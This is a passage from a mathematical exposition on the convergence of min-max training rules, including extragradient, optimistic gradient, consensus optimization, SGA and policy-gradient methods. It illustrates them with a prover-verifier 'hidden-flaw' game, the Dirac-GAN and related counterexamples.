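The ordinary step leaves out the $-h^2$ term, which pulls inward. At $h=0.1$, the proximal step multiplies the squared distance by 0.990099 and extragradient multiplies it by 0.9901.

### Linear rates and conditioning

Convergence is *linear* when the distance to equilibrium falls by at least a fixed factor at each step. Mokhtari and colleagues prove linear convergence of the last iterate for both the optimistic and extragradient updates, in bilinear games with an invertible matrix and in smooth strongly convex-concave games. The players need on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium. The *condition number* $\kappa$ is $\sigma_{\max}^2/\sigma_{\min}^2$ in a bilinear game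 and $L/\mu$ in a strongly convex-concave game, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change.

Conditioning matters because the strongest interaction between the players limits the step size, and convergence with that step is slow where the interaction is weakest. Suppose a prover and a verifier play two hidden-flaw games at once, and the second has a tenth of the stakes. The singular values are 1 and 0.1, so $\kappa=100$. With $h=0.7$, extragradient halves the distance to equilibrium in about 5 steps in the first game but needs about 284 in the second.

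*Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) gives the optimistic rule's exact convergence rate for every payoff matrix, including matrices that are not square or not invertible. The rule converges if the step size $h$ is below $1/(\sqrt3\,\sigma_{\max})$, which generalises the limit of 0.58 for the hidden-flaw game. If there are several equilibria, the players converge to the one closest to where they started. The rate depends only on the step size and the nonzero singular values, so adding parameters does not by itself slow convergence.

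De Montbrun and Renault also study bilinear games that are not zero-sum. When one player's payoff matrix is a multiple of the other's, as in a fully cooperative game, the optimistic rule either converges to a Nash equilibrium or sends both players' payoffs to infinity. They regard the second outcome as a form of cooperation.

*Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Azizian and others that consensus optimization converges linearly in any convex-concave game where the singular values of the game Jacobian stay above a positive constant. The proof also covers SGA in bilinear games, where the two update rules are the same.

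The dependence on $\kappa$ can be improved, but not by any of the basic rules. *Optimal Extragradient-Based Stochastic Bilinearly-Coupled Saddle-Point Optimization* (Du, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower bound of order $\sqrt\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ for bilinear games. It also reports that extragradient's $\kappa$ is the best possible for methods that use a fixed number of gradient evaluations and only the last iterate, without momentum or restarts. The paper's own algorithm reaches the lower bound by applying extragradient to the interaction between the players and Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum, to each player's own loss, and by restarting on a schedule. In the example with two games, this reduces the factor from 100 to 10.

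### When the last iterate is slower than the average

A general convex-concave game may have neither a minimum curvature nor a smallest singular value, so no single linear rate covers all such games. Theorems for this class usually measure progress by the *primal-dual gap*, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. A strategy's **exploitability** is how much an opponent gains against it by best-responding. In the hidden-flaw game, the primal-dual gap, measured in probability of catching the flaw, is $|x|+|y|$.

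*Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, for both rules, the gap of the averaged iterate falls like $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The argument again treats the rules as proximal steps with a small error. Golowich and colleagues prove that extragradient's last iterate satisfies

$$|\xi(w_T)|\le\frac{2D}{h\sqrt T},$$

where $D$ is a bound on the starting distance from equilibrium. The gap also falls like $1/\sqrt T$. The proof first bounds the sum of the squared gradient lengths over the whole run, so at least one iterate must have a short gradient. It then shows that the gradient cannot grow much afterwards.

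The constants are conservative. The theorem requires $h\le1/(30L)$, and with the largest permitted step the bound is $60LD/\sqrt T$. The gradient norm at the starting point is at most $LD$, and the bound does not improve on $LD$ before step 3,600.

The theorem also requires the game Jacobian to change at a limited rate. Golowich and colleagues thought this condition was necessary but left the question open. Chavdarova and colleagues dropped it for the optimistic rule and proved a $1/\sqrt T$ rate for the best iterate so far. They also proved that the last iterate eventually converges, but gave no rate. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues report in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) that several papers from 2022 tightened the last-iterate results under weaker conditions.

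The rate of $1/\sqrt T$ is the best possible for extragradient's last iterate, and bilinear games are enough to prove it. This is consistent with extragradient's linear rate on any fixed bilinear game, because the worst game changes with $T$. Take the hidden-flaw game with its stakes scaled by $\sigma$. After $T$ steps of extragradient, the distance to the equilibrium is about $e^{-h^2\sigma^2T/2}$ times the starting distance, and the gradient's length is $\sigma$ times the remaining distance. The final gradient is short if $\sigma$ is large, because the players converge quickly, or if $\sigma$ is tiny, because the gradient was short from the start. The worst case is $\sigma=1/(h\sqrt T)$, where the gradient's length is still about $0.61/(h\sqrt T)$ times the starting distance.

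For $h=0.1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the worst case is $\sigma=0.1$. The last iterate is then only 39 per cent closer to equilibrium than the starting point. The players have circled the equilibrium about sixteen times, and the distance from their average position to equilibrium is at most 2 per cent of the starting distance. Neural networks can't directly use the average's better rate because their training normally produces the last iterate.

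*Anchoring* gives the last iterate some of the advantage of the average. The trainer mixes each new point with the starting point, using a weight that fades over time:

$$w_{t+1}=\frac{1}{t+2}\,w_0+\frac{t+1}{t+2}\,E(w_t),$$

where $E$ is one extragradient step. In a bilinear game $E$ is linear apart from a shift. Working through the first few steps shows that the anchored point $w_t$ is exactly the average of the first $t+1$ points of an ordinary extragradient run. The anchored last iterate therefore converges at the $1/T$ rate of the average. In the example above it would be within 2 per cent of the starting distance. The lower bound by Golowich and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes the same rule at every step and the anchoring weight changes. (They show that merely shrinking extragradient's step size over time does not help.) The identity with the average depends on linearity,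 however, and fails in a game with curvature.

### Probabilities and forgetful algorithms

In the results so far, the parameters can take any value. In a matrix game, each player has a finite list of actions, and its parameters are probabilities that must add up to 1. The standard method for such games is *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its payoff and then rescales. It can spiral outwards, towards strategies that put almost all their probability on a few actions. **Optimistic multiplicative weights** replaces the payoff in the exponent with twice the current payoff minus the previous one.

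*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) summarises the proven results for this method in two-player zero-sum games. The average iterate converges at a rate of $1/T$. The last iterate also converges, and does so linearly if the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, but the rate depends on the game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) shows that, with a constant step size, no bound on the last iterate's error can depend only on the number of actions and the number of steps. Even with two actions per player, convergence can take arbitrarily long, depending on the game.

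The paper attributes the slowness to a lack of *forgetfulness*. Optimistic multiplicative weights is a version of follow-the-regularised-leader, which bases each choice on the sum of all past payoffs. Suppose one of two actions has a payoff 0.1 lower than the other's for 1,000 steps, and the step size is 0.1. The logarithm of the odds against that action grows by 10, so its probability falls from one half to about 0.00005. If the payoffs then reverse, the probability takes about another 1,000 steps to return to one half, and it stays below 1 per cent for the first 500.

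The optimistic gradient rule behaves differently when the player projects its parameters back onto the set of valid probabilities after every step. A probability that has reached zero stays there, and the algorithm does not store how much further the gradient would have pushed it, so the probability starts to rise soon after the payoffs reverse. The 2024 paper proves the same slowness for follow-the-regularised-leader with a squared-distance penalty, so the entropy in multiplicative weights isn't the cause. Without constraints, that algorithm is identical to the optimistic gradient rule.

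A very long trial step can also make multiplicative weights forgetful. Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, keep the real step short but make the trial step so long that each player's trial strategy is nearly a best response to the opponent. They proved last-iterate convergence for games with a unique equilibrium. On random games, their method was about ten times faster than optimistic multiplicative weights when the games were small, and hundreds of times faster for some larger ones. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) adds concrete rates and finds that the method avoids the slowdown in the 2024 counterexample. The trade-off is higher *regret*, the amount a player loses during training compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

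Lazarsfeld and colleagues extend the linear rates to *harmonic games*, which can have more than two players and need not be zero-sum. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses that players would each get from switching actions on their own have a weighted sum of zero at every combination of actions. The hidden-flaw game is harmonic because, at every combination of actions, one player would gain by switching exactly as much as the other would lose. Every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions is also harmonic.

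In these games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the divergence from equilibrium is at most a constant times $e^{-\gamma h^2t}$ for both optimistic and extragradient versions of follow-the-regularised-leader. The result needs a mild regularity condition but not a unique equilibrium. Like Mokhtari and colleagues, they compare the practical algorithms with an implicit step. They also prove that, in a subclass of harmonic games, the version without optimism moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate. Because $\gamma$ depends on the game, the convergence theorem is consistent with arbitrarily slow convergence in some games. Like the other results on matrix games above, it assumes that each player knows the exact expected payoff of every action.

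### Noise cancels the inward pull

Sampled training never has exact gradients. Suppose each gradient estimate in the hidden-flaw game has a random error $n$ that is zero on average, with $\mathbb E|n|^2=s^2$. Extragradient makes an error $n_1$ in the trial step and $n_2$ in the real step, which gives

$$z'=(1+ih-h^2)\,z-ih^2n_1-hn_2.$$

If the two errors are independent, the expected squared distance after the step is

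$$\mathbb E|z'|^2=(1-h^2+h^4)|z|^2+(h^2+h^4)\,s^2.$$

Contraction removes about $h^2|z|^2$ at each step and noise adds about $h^2s^2$. The two balance when

$$\mathbb E|z|^2=s^2\,\frac{1+h^2}{1-h^2}.$$

So the players keep moving around the equilibrium at a typical distance of about $s$. Reducing the step size $h$ barely shrinks that distance, because contraction and noise are both proportional to $h^2$. The optimistic rule has the same problem, because its contraction is also of order $h^2$. When stochastic gradient descent minimises a single curved loss, contraction is proportional to $h$ and only the noise to $h^2$, so small steps do make the final error small.

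With the basic policy-gradient estimate from one round of play, $s$ is about 1 near the centre, which is larger than $x$ or $y$ can be, since neither can exceed one half. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces $s$ to 0.1, and the verifier's probability of checking the first step then typically fluctuates by about 7 percentage points.

*On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves that with a constant step size, the last iterate of stochastic extragradient only reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In general, it does not converge even if the step size falls to zero. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) reaches the same conclusion with a counterexample.

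Strong convexity makes small steps useful again. With a weak pull of strength $a$ towards the centre, which KL regularisation can supply, the contraction is about $2ha+h^2$ and the squared distance settles near $s^2h/(2a+h)$. For $a=0.01$, the squared distance settles near a third of $s^2$ at $h=0.01$ and about 5 per cent of $s^2$ at $h=0.001$.

### Sampling different questions for the two steps

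Noise can also make extragradient diverge. Suppose the prover and the verifier play a separate hidden-flaw game on each of $n$ questions, with separate parameters for each question. The trainer picks one question at random for the trial step and another for the real step, and computes the exact gradient for each. If the trial step moves the parameters for question 3 and the real step then uses question 7, the parameters for question 7 are still where they started. The real step is then an ordinary gradient step, which multiplies the squared distance on that question by $1+h^2$. The intended factor of $1-h^2+h^4$ applies only when both draws pick the same question. On average the factor is

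$$1+h^2-\frac{2h^2-h^4}{n},$$

which is above 1 for any $n\ge2$.

*Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) proves that for any small threshold there is a game where stochastic extragradient diverges geometrically at every step size above the threshold. The game can even be strongly convex-concave, though only weakly. With full gradients, extragradient converges linearly in the same game.

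*Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the same sample for both steps, so that the pair again approximates an implicit step. In the example with $n$ questions, the factor is then always $1-h^2+h^4$ and the players converge. They reach the equilibrium itself because every question's gradient is zero there, so the noise disappears as they approach.

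This does not happen when the noise comes from sampling the players' actions. At the equilibrium of the hidden-flaw game, both players must randomize, so one round of play gives a noisy gradient even at the exact solution. If both steps have the same error, the neighbourhood is the same as the one calculated above.

### Repairs for persistent noise

The method in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* uses two step sizes, with a trial step that is longer than the real one. If the trial step has length 1 and the real step has length $h$, contraction in the hidden-flaw game is about $2h$ per step and noise adds $2h^2s^2$. The squared distance settles at

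$$\frac{h}{1-h}\,s^2,$$

which does go to zero with $h$. With 100 rounds per estimate and $h=0.01$, the typical distance falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the trainer gradually reduces both steps, with the real one shrinking faster, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium. The paper proves a rate of $1/t$ for bilinear games. Li and colleagues point out that this proof requires noise of bounded variance, which rules out noise that grows with the parameters.

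Consensus optimization and SGA with a fixed weight of 1 have the same contraction in this game as the long trial step, so they would also benefit from small steps. This holds only if the trainer can estimate the correction term without bias, for example with independent samples for the Jacobian and the gradient.

Li and colleagues keep a single step size, reuse the same sample in both steps, and average the iterates instead. To see why averaging works, add up all the updates over a run of $T$ steps:

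$$w_T-w_0=-h\sum_t\left(\xi(\tilde w_t)+n_t\right).$$

Dividing by $hT$ shows that the average gradient at the trial points equals minus the average noise, plus a term of order $1/(hT)$ from the starting and final positions. In the hidden-flaw game the average gradient has the same length as the average position, so the distance of the averaged trial point from equilibrium falls like $s/\sqrt T$. Li and colleagues prove a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ for bilinear games, where $K$ is the number of samples, even if the noise grows with the parameters. If the trainer knows a lower bound on the smallest singular value, periodically restarting from the current average makes the influence of the starting point disappear exponentially fast. The method relies on averaged parameters both with and without restarts.

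*Variance reduction* shrinks the gradient noise itself. The trainer occasionally computes the exact gradient over the whole dataset and stores it with a copy of the current parameters. For each later sample, it computes how much that sample's gradient differs between the current parameters and the stored copy, then adds the difference to the stored full gradient. As the players and the stored copy approach the equilibrium, these differences shrink and the noise fades. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* combines this method with extragradient. Mokhtari and colleagues describe its setting as strongly convex-concave games whose loss is a finite sum. A fixed list of questions fits the finite-sum condition, but the arguments a model samples do not, because they change with each new policy.

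The trainer could also increase the batch size during training, which makes $s$ itself go to zero. Another option is anchoring. Du and colleagues report a proof by Ryu and others that noisy gradient descent-ascent with anchoring converges with probability 1 in strictly convex-concave games. The hidden-flaw game is bilinear, so it is not strictly convex-concave and the theorem does not cover it.

Even the best method has to pay for noise in samples. For bilinear games, the number of steps that Du and colleagues prove sufficient has two parts: the $\sqrt\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ that would be needed without noise, and a statistical term of order

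$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma_{\min}^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

They show that the statistical term is optimal up to a constant factor, so halving the target distance quadruples the number of samples needed, whatever the update rule. In the example with two games and one round of play per estimate, getting within 0.1 of equilibrium takes on the order of 10,000 samples because of noise, but would take a few dozen steps with exact gradients.

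## Proofs and counterexamples for neural-network losses

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so games between networks fail the monotonicity condition that the theorems for convex-concave games rely on. The remaining guarantees are mostly local. If the players are close to a fixed point, where the game gradient is zero, the Jacobian there determines whether they converge to it. Further away, there are few guarantees and a number of counterexamples.

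### Convergence near a fixed point

Close to a fixed point $w^*$, each update rule approximately multiplies $w-w^*$ by a constant matrix. If every eigenvalue of that matrix has absolute value below 1, the players converge to $w^*$ at a linear rate from any start that is close enough, though the theorem gives no figure for how close. Simultaneous updates with small steps meet this condition if every eigenvalue of $J$ has a positive real part, as shown earlier, and Mescheder and colleagues prove the same for alternating updates.

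Consensus optimization replaces $J$ with $J+\gamma J^\top J$. For any nonzero vector $u$,

$$u^\top(J+\gamma J^\top J)u=u^\top Su+\gamma|Ju|^2.$$

If $S$ has no negative eigenvalues and $J$ is invertible, the right-hand side is positive, so every eigenvalue of the new matrix has a positive real part. Both conditions hold at any local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game where the Jacobian is invertible, so consensus optimization with small steps converges locally to that equilibrium.

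Mescheder and colleagues also bound the ratio of an eigenvalue's imaginary part to its real part, a ratio that limits the step size. Their published bound is too small. In the hidden-flaw game the eigenvalues are $\gamma\pm i$, so the ratio is $1/\gamma$, but their formula gives $1/(2\gamma)$. Correcting the last step of the proof gives a bound of $\alpha/(\gamma\rho^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest singular value of $A$ and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $J$. Their conclusion still holds, because a large enough weight $\gamma$ makes the ratio as small as we like.

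The drawback of a large enough weight is that it makes *any* fixed point with an invertible Jacobian attracting, whether it is an equilibrium, a saddle or a maximum. Suppose the most negative eigenvalue of $S$ is $-s$. Since $|Ju|\ge\rho|u|$, the right-hand side of the same identity is positive for every $u$ once $\gamma>s/\rho^2$. The one-player maximum described earlier is a special case.

For SGA, Letcher and colleagues prove local convergence to every stable fixed point if the step is small and

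$$0<\gamma<\frac{4}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $S$. If the curvatures range from 0 to 100, the weight has to be below 0.04. The limit comes from a term $\gamma\,\xi^\top AS\xi$, which can have either sign and can turn the correction away from the fixed point when $S$ and $A$ do not commute. In the hidden-flaw game $\delta=0$ and there is no limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: with one parameter per player, every positive weight works.

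### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce a GAN to one parameter per player. All the real data sit at the point 0, and the generator puts all its output at the point $\theta$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means "more likely fake". With the usual logarithmic loss the game gradient is

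$$\xi=(g\psi,\,-g\theta),\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta\psi}},$$

where $g$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the generator's output being real. Near the equilibrium at $\theta=\psi=0$ we have $g\approx\tfrac12$, so this is the hidden-flaw game at half speed. The eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$, simultaneous steps move outwards, and alternating steps circle.

The circling occurs because the discriminator's slope $\psi$ does not affect the discriminator's loss when the generator is exactly right, at $\theta=0$. Nothing flattens the slope there, and any nonzero slope pushes the generator off the data again. Taking several discriminator steps per generator step does not help, because it changes the speed of rotation but adds no damping. The paper argues that the same thing can happen in large GANs when the data lie on a surface of lower dimension than the space around them, as natural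 images probably do.

Consensus optimization changes the eigenvalues to $\gamma/4\pm i/2$, so it converges near the equilibrium. The 2018 paper warns that the method can introduce false attractors in deep networks, but it gives no example and analyzes the Dirac-GAN only near the equilibrium. Farther from the equilibrium, consensus optimization does introduce false attractors in the Dirac-GAN.

The consensus penalty is proportional to $g^2(\theta^2+\psi^2)$. It is small near the equilibrium, but also wherever the discriminator classifies the output as fake so confidently that $g$ is close to zero and neither player gets much gradient. With $\gamma=10$, the weight Mescheder and colleagues used in 2017 to fit a mixture of Gaussians, the update at $\theta=1$, $\psi=2$ points in the direction $(0.87,\,0.46)$. This increases both parameters, moving them farther from equilibrium. Infinitely small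 plain gradient steps would keep the distance constant.

The players also never return to equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, their distance from it grows whenever $\theta\psi$ exceeds about 0.74, and from this start $\theta\psi$ never falls below 2. The distance grows without limit while the discriminator keeps rejecting the output with at least 88 per cent confidence. The proof of local convergence is correct, but the same rule with the same weight fails from a start only 2.2 units from equilibrium.

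### Stable points that are not equilibria

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, compare the points where different rules can settle in a zero-sum game. They call a fixed point stable for a rule if, for all small enough steps, no eigenvalue of the update has absolute value above 1. Provided no eigenvalue of $J$ is purely imaginary at the local Nash equilibria in question, they prove that

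$$\text{local Nash}\ \subset\ \text{stable for descent-ascent}\ \subset\ \text{stable for the optimistic rule},$$

and that both inclusions can be strict. They also prove that, from almost every starting point, neither rule converges to a fixed point that is unstable for it. (For the optimistic rule this needs an extra condition, that the payoff's matrix of second derivatives is invertible everywhere.)

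The hidden-flaw game shows one way the second inclusion can be strict, and there the extra point is the one we want. For the first inclusion, consider the payoff

$$xy-0.05x^2-0.1y^2,$$

which the prover minimises and the verifier maximises. If the verifier stays at $y=0$, the prover gains by moving off centre in either direction, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. Yet the eigenvalues there are about $0.05\pm0.99i$, and plain simultaneous steps converge to it for $h$ below 0.1. The verifier's response is what holds the prover in place. If the verifier responds optimally to $x$, the payoff becomes $2.45x^2$, and the prover's best choice is $x=0$ after all. It is not obvious that this is a bad place for training to end.

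Finite steps can also stabilise points that are harder to defend as solutions because both players have an incentive to leave them. In the unstable game from the discussion of SGA's alignment test, each player's incentive to leave the centre has strength $\epsilon$, and the eigenvalues are $-\epsilon\pm i$. Extragradient and the optimistic rule reduce the distance from the centre by a fraction of about $h^2/2$ per step, while the incentive increases it by about $h\epsilon$. Both methods therefore converge to the centre when $h$ is above roughly $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $h=0.1$, extragradient multiplies the squared distance by 0.992 per step. The centre is still unstable for the optimistic rule under the classification by Daskalakis and Panageas, which considers arbitrarily small steps.

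### Cycles that contain no fixed point

Smaller steps avoid that outcome, but training can still fail to reach a fixed point. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) studies a family of methods with noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink to zero. The family includes gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and the optimistic rule, along with alternating versions, schedules with several steps for one player, and methods that estimate gradients from payoffs alone. As the steps shrink, the differences between these methods vanish, and in the long run they all follow the same equation, $\dot w=-\xi(w)$. If that equation has an attracting set, they can all end up in it, and the paper shows that such a set can lack a fixed point even when the game is almost bilinear.

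A variant of the hidden-flaw game shows how this happens. Give each player a slight reason to leave the centre and a slight reason to avoid extremes:

$$\ell_1=xy+\epsilon\left(3x^4-\tfrac12x^2\right),\qquad \ell_2=-xy+\epsilon\left(3y^4-\tfrac12y^2\right).$$

(The two losses do not sum to zero, but the added terms each involve one player's parameter only, so a zero-sum game with the same gradients exists.) For small $\epsilon$ the players move in near-circles of radius $r$, and averaging over a circle gives

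$$\frac{d(r^2)}{dt}=2\epsilon r^2(1-9r^2).$$

The only fixed point is the centre, and it is unstable. Players who start anywhere else drift towards the circle $r=1/3$ and end up moving around it, with the verifier's probability of checking the first step swinging between 17 and 83 per cent.

With a constant step $h$, extragradient's inward pull shrinks the cycle to $r^2=(1-h/2\epsilon)/9$. At $\epsilon=0.01$ and $h=0.01$, the radius is still 0.24. For the same $\epsilon$, the cycle disappears above $h=0.02$ and the players converge to the centre, the false equilibrium described above. SGA with a weight well above $\epsilon$ also converges there. The theorem about cycles does not apply directly to SGA or consensus optimization with a fixed weight, because their corrections do not vanish as the steps shrink.

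I don't attribute this failure to the update rules, because the game has no local Nash equilibrium and therefore no good point for them to converge to.

Hsieh and colleagues also describe a case where an unstable cycle surrounds a good solution. Reversing the sign of $\epsilon$ in the example produces such a cycle. Players who start inside $r=1/3$ now move towards the centre, while those who start outside drift towards the edge of the allowed probabilities. Extragradient with $|\epsilon|=0.01$ and $h=0.01$ moves the boundary out to 0.41, so more starting points lead to the centre. Sampling noise can still carry the players across the boundary, and Hsieh and colleagues show that in games of this kind noisy methods can, with high probability, end up away from the desirable solution.

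### Impossibility and hardness

Hsieh and colleagues cite two results from the same period which suggest that no cleverer rule would avoid all these failures. Letcher shows that in some zero-sum games every "reasonable" deterministic algorithm may fail to converge, where "reasonable" includes avoiding unstable points. The cycle example shows why. If the only fixed point is one that a reasonable algorithm should leave, the algorithm must either converge to it anyway or never converge. Daskalakis and others show that no algorithm can reach a critical point in polynomial time in general constrained min-max problems, even with exact gradients. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds approximate critical points efficiently.

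Letcher and colleagues note that finding an exact Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as a class of problems that always have solutions but have no known fast algorithm. All of these worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they do not establish how often a game between two trained networks behaves like the constructed ones.

### The case for damping and alternation

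The simplest alternative to a new update rule is to add damping to the losses and keep ordinary gradient steps. In the Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared slope of the discriminator, adding $\gamma\psi^2/2$ to its loss. The eigenvalues become

$$\frac\gamma2\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}.$$

The eigenvalues have positive real parts for any positive $\gamma$, so damping one player is enough, and at $\gamma=1$ the rotation disappears. The penalty does not move the equilibrium, because the discriminator is already flat there. The 2018 paper extends the result to general GANs, showing that simultaneous and alternating steps both converge locally at a linear rate with this penalty. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, which may not be true of real models, and that the discriminator can detect any small deviation.

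Once there is some damping, alternating steps have a large advantage over simultaneous ones. Take the hidden-flaw game with stakes $\sigma$ and a pull of strength $a$ towards the centre for each player. With the prover moving first,

$$x'=(1-ha)x-h\sigma y,\qquad y'=(1-ha)y+h\sigma x'.$$

The matrix of this update has determinant $(1-ha)^2$ for every $\sigma$. As long as $h\sigma$ is below about 2, its eigenvalues are a complex pair, so both have absolute value $1-ha$ and rotation doesn't slow convergence. With simultaneous steps, rotation means $h$ must be below about $2a/\sigma^2$ for the updates to converge.

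To compare the rules, suppose the players play two such games at once, one with $\sigma=1$ and one with negligible stakes, with $a=0.01$ in both. The step size must be small enough for the first game to be stable, and each rule below uses about half its largest stable step.

| Rule | Step size | Steps to halve the slower game's distance | Gradients per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous descent-ascent | 0.01 | 13,900 | 13,900 |
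| Alternating descent-ascent | 1 | 69 | 69 |
| Extragradient | 0.5 | 139 | 278 |
| Optimistic | 0.29 | 239 | 239 |

The number of steps grows like $1/a^2$ for simultaneous steps and like $1/a$ for alternation, extragradient and the optimistic rule. Alternation achieves the same scaling as the other two without storing gradients or requiring a second evaluation.

This calculation assumes exact gradients, a quadratic game and the same pull on both players. If the pulls differ, the factor per step is the geometric mean of $1-ha_1$ and $1-ha_2$. The comparison also depends on including the weakly coupled game. With only the $\sigma=1$ game, extragradient needs the five steps found earlier. Without damping, alternating steps never converge. The case for the plain method is therefore strongest when training already includes a penalty, such as KL regularisation, that does not pull the players towards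 the wrong point.

### General-sum games

Most prover-verifier games are not zero-sum, so the zero-sum theorems do not automatically apply to them. Any game can be made formally zero-sum by adding a player with no parameters whose loss is minus the sum of the other players' losses. Letcher and colleagues use this construction to point out that being zero-sum constrains a game very little once it has more than two players. The two-player theorems depend on every interaction being a conflict.

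Suppose that with probability $c$ the prover's argument is sound. The decisive step then contains the key evidence, and the prover wants the verifier to check it. Otherwise the decisive step contains a flaw. If the prover uses one policy for where to put the decisive step, the losses are

$$\ell_1=(1-2c)\,xy,\qquad \ell_2=-xy.$$

When $c < 1/2$, the players still circle, at speed $\sqrt{1-2c}$. Dividing the prover's loss by $1-2c$ recovers the hidden-flaw game, so the zero-sum results apply with a smaller step for the prover. But in a large model, the balance between conflict and cooperation probably varies across questions that share parameters. If so, no single rescaling works for all of them.

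When $c$ is above one half, the interaction is mainly cooperative, and the outcome is the same as in the earlier game where both players minimise $xy$. Plain gradient steps and SGA with small steps move away from the centre, while consensus optimization converges to it if the weight is above $1/\sqrt{2c-1}$. With $c=0.75$ and a weight of 1.5, consensus optimization would keep the verifier checking the decisive step only half the time, although the players could coordinate so that the verifier checks it every time.

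SGA's formulation for any number of players does help here, since it needs no zero-sum assumption and its correction ignores the purely cooperative part of the interaction. Its convergence theorem covers less than one might hope. It requires $S$ to have no negative eigenvalues, but in this game $S$ has eigenvalues $\pm c$, so the theorem does not cover the centre for any positive $c$. (SGA does in fact converge there for $c$ below one half, as a direct calculation shows.)

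A stable fixed point also doesn't have to be a Nash equilibrium. In Letcher and colleagues' example, $\ell_1=x^3+xy$ and $\ell_2=-xy$, the origin is stable, yet the first player can lower its loss by moving to a slightly negative $x$. They defend stability as the better target because the second player's response would later punish the move. That defence is reasonable if the aim is for training to settle, but stability doesn't ensure an honest prover or an accurate verifier.

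## Proofs for policy-gradient methods in zero-sum games

The parameters in the theorems on matrix games are the players' probabilities. A language model stores logits instead and converts them into probabilities with the *softmax* function,

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}},$$

where $\theta_a$ is the logit of action $a$. The expected payoff of a matrix game is linear in each player's probabilities but not convex in its logits. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, point out that rewriting the game in logits therefore loses the property that the convex-concave theorems need. They analyse how the policy itself moves instead.

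### Natural policy gradient as multiplicative weights

Let $q(a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy, and $\bar q$ the average of $q$ under the player's own policy. The gradient of expected payoff with respect to $\theta_a$ is $\pi(a)(q(a)-\bar q)$, so learning slows when one action dominates. For the same difference in payoff, a prover that hides the flaw in the first step 99 per cent of the time gets a gradient 25 times smaller than one that chooses where to hide it by tossing a fair coin.

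The *natural policy gradient* corrects this by measuring the length of a step by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, not by the change in the logits. For a small change $\delta$ in the logits this divergence is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, with $F=\operatorname{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$. The ordinary gradient is exactly $Fq$, so undoing $F$ leaves $q$. ($F$ has no inverse, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, but for the same reason the missing constant doesn't matter.) A step of size $h$ adds $hq(a)$ to each logit, which gives

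$$\pi'(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{hq(a)}.$$

This is the multiplicative weights rule, which can spiral outwards in matrix games. Natural policy gradient with exact payoffs has the same problem.

### Extragradient and optimistic steps for policies

Cen, Wei and Chi add an entropy bonus to each player's payoff. Write $\mu$ for the verifier's policy, $\nu$ for the prover's, and $M$ for the matrix of payoffs to the verifier. The players now solve

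$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\ \mu^\top M\nu+\alpha\mathcal H(\mu)-\alpha\mathcal H(\nu),\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

Up to a constant, the bonus is a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. For any $\alpha>0$, the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, the *quantal response equilibrium*, where each player chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by $\alpha$. In the hidden-flaw game, both players still choose each of their two actions with probability 1/2.

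A natural-gradient step in this game is $\mu'\propto\mu^{1-h\alpha}e^{hM\nu}$, with powers and exponentials taken action by action. Equivalently, the verifier multiplies each logit by $1-h\alpha$ and then adds $h$ times the action's payoff.

The *predictive update* is the extragradient version, with bars marking the trial policies:

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar\mu_{t+1}&\propto\mu_t^{1-h\alpha}e^{hM\nu_t}, & \bar\nu_{t+1}&\propto\nu_t^{1-h\alpha}e^{-hM^\top\mu_t},\\
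\mu_{t+1}&\propto\mu_t^{1-h\alpha}e^{hM\bar\nu_{t+1}}, & \nu_{t+1}&\propto\nu_t^{1-h\alpha}e^{-hM^\top\bar\mu_{t+1}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The *entropy-regularised optimistic multiplicative weights* rule reuses the payoffs from the previous trial policies, so its trial step is

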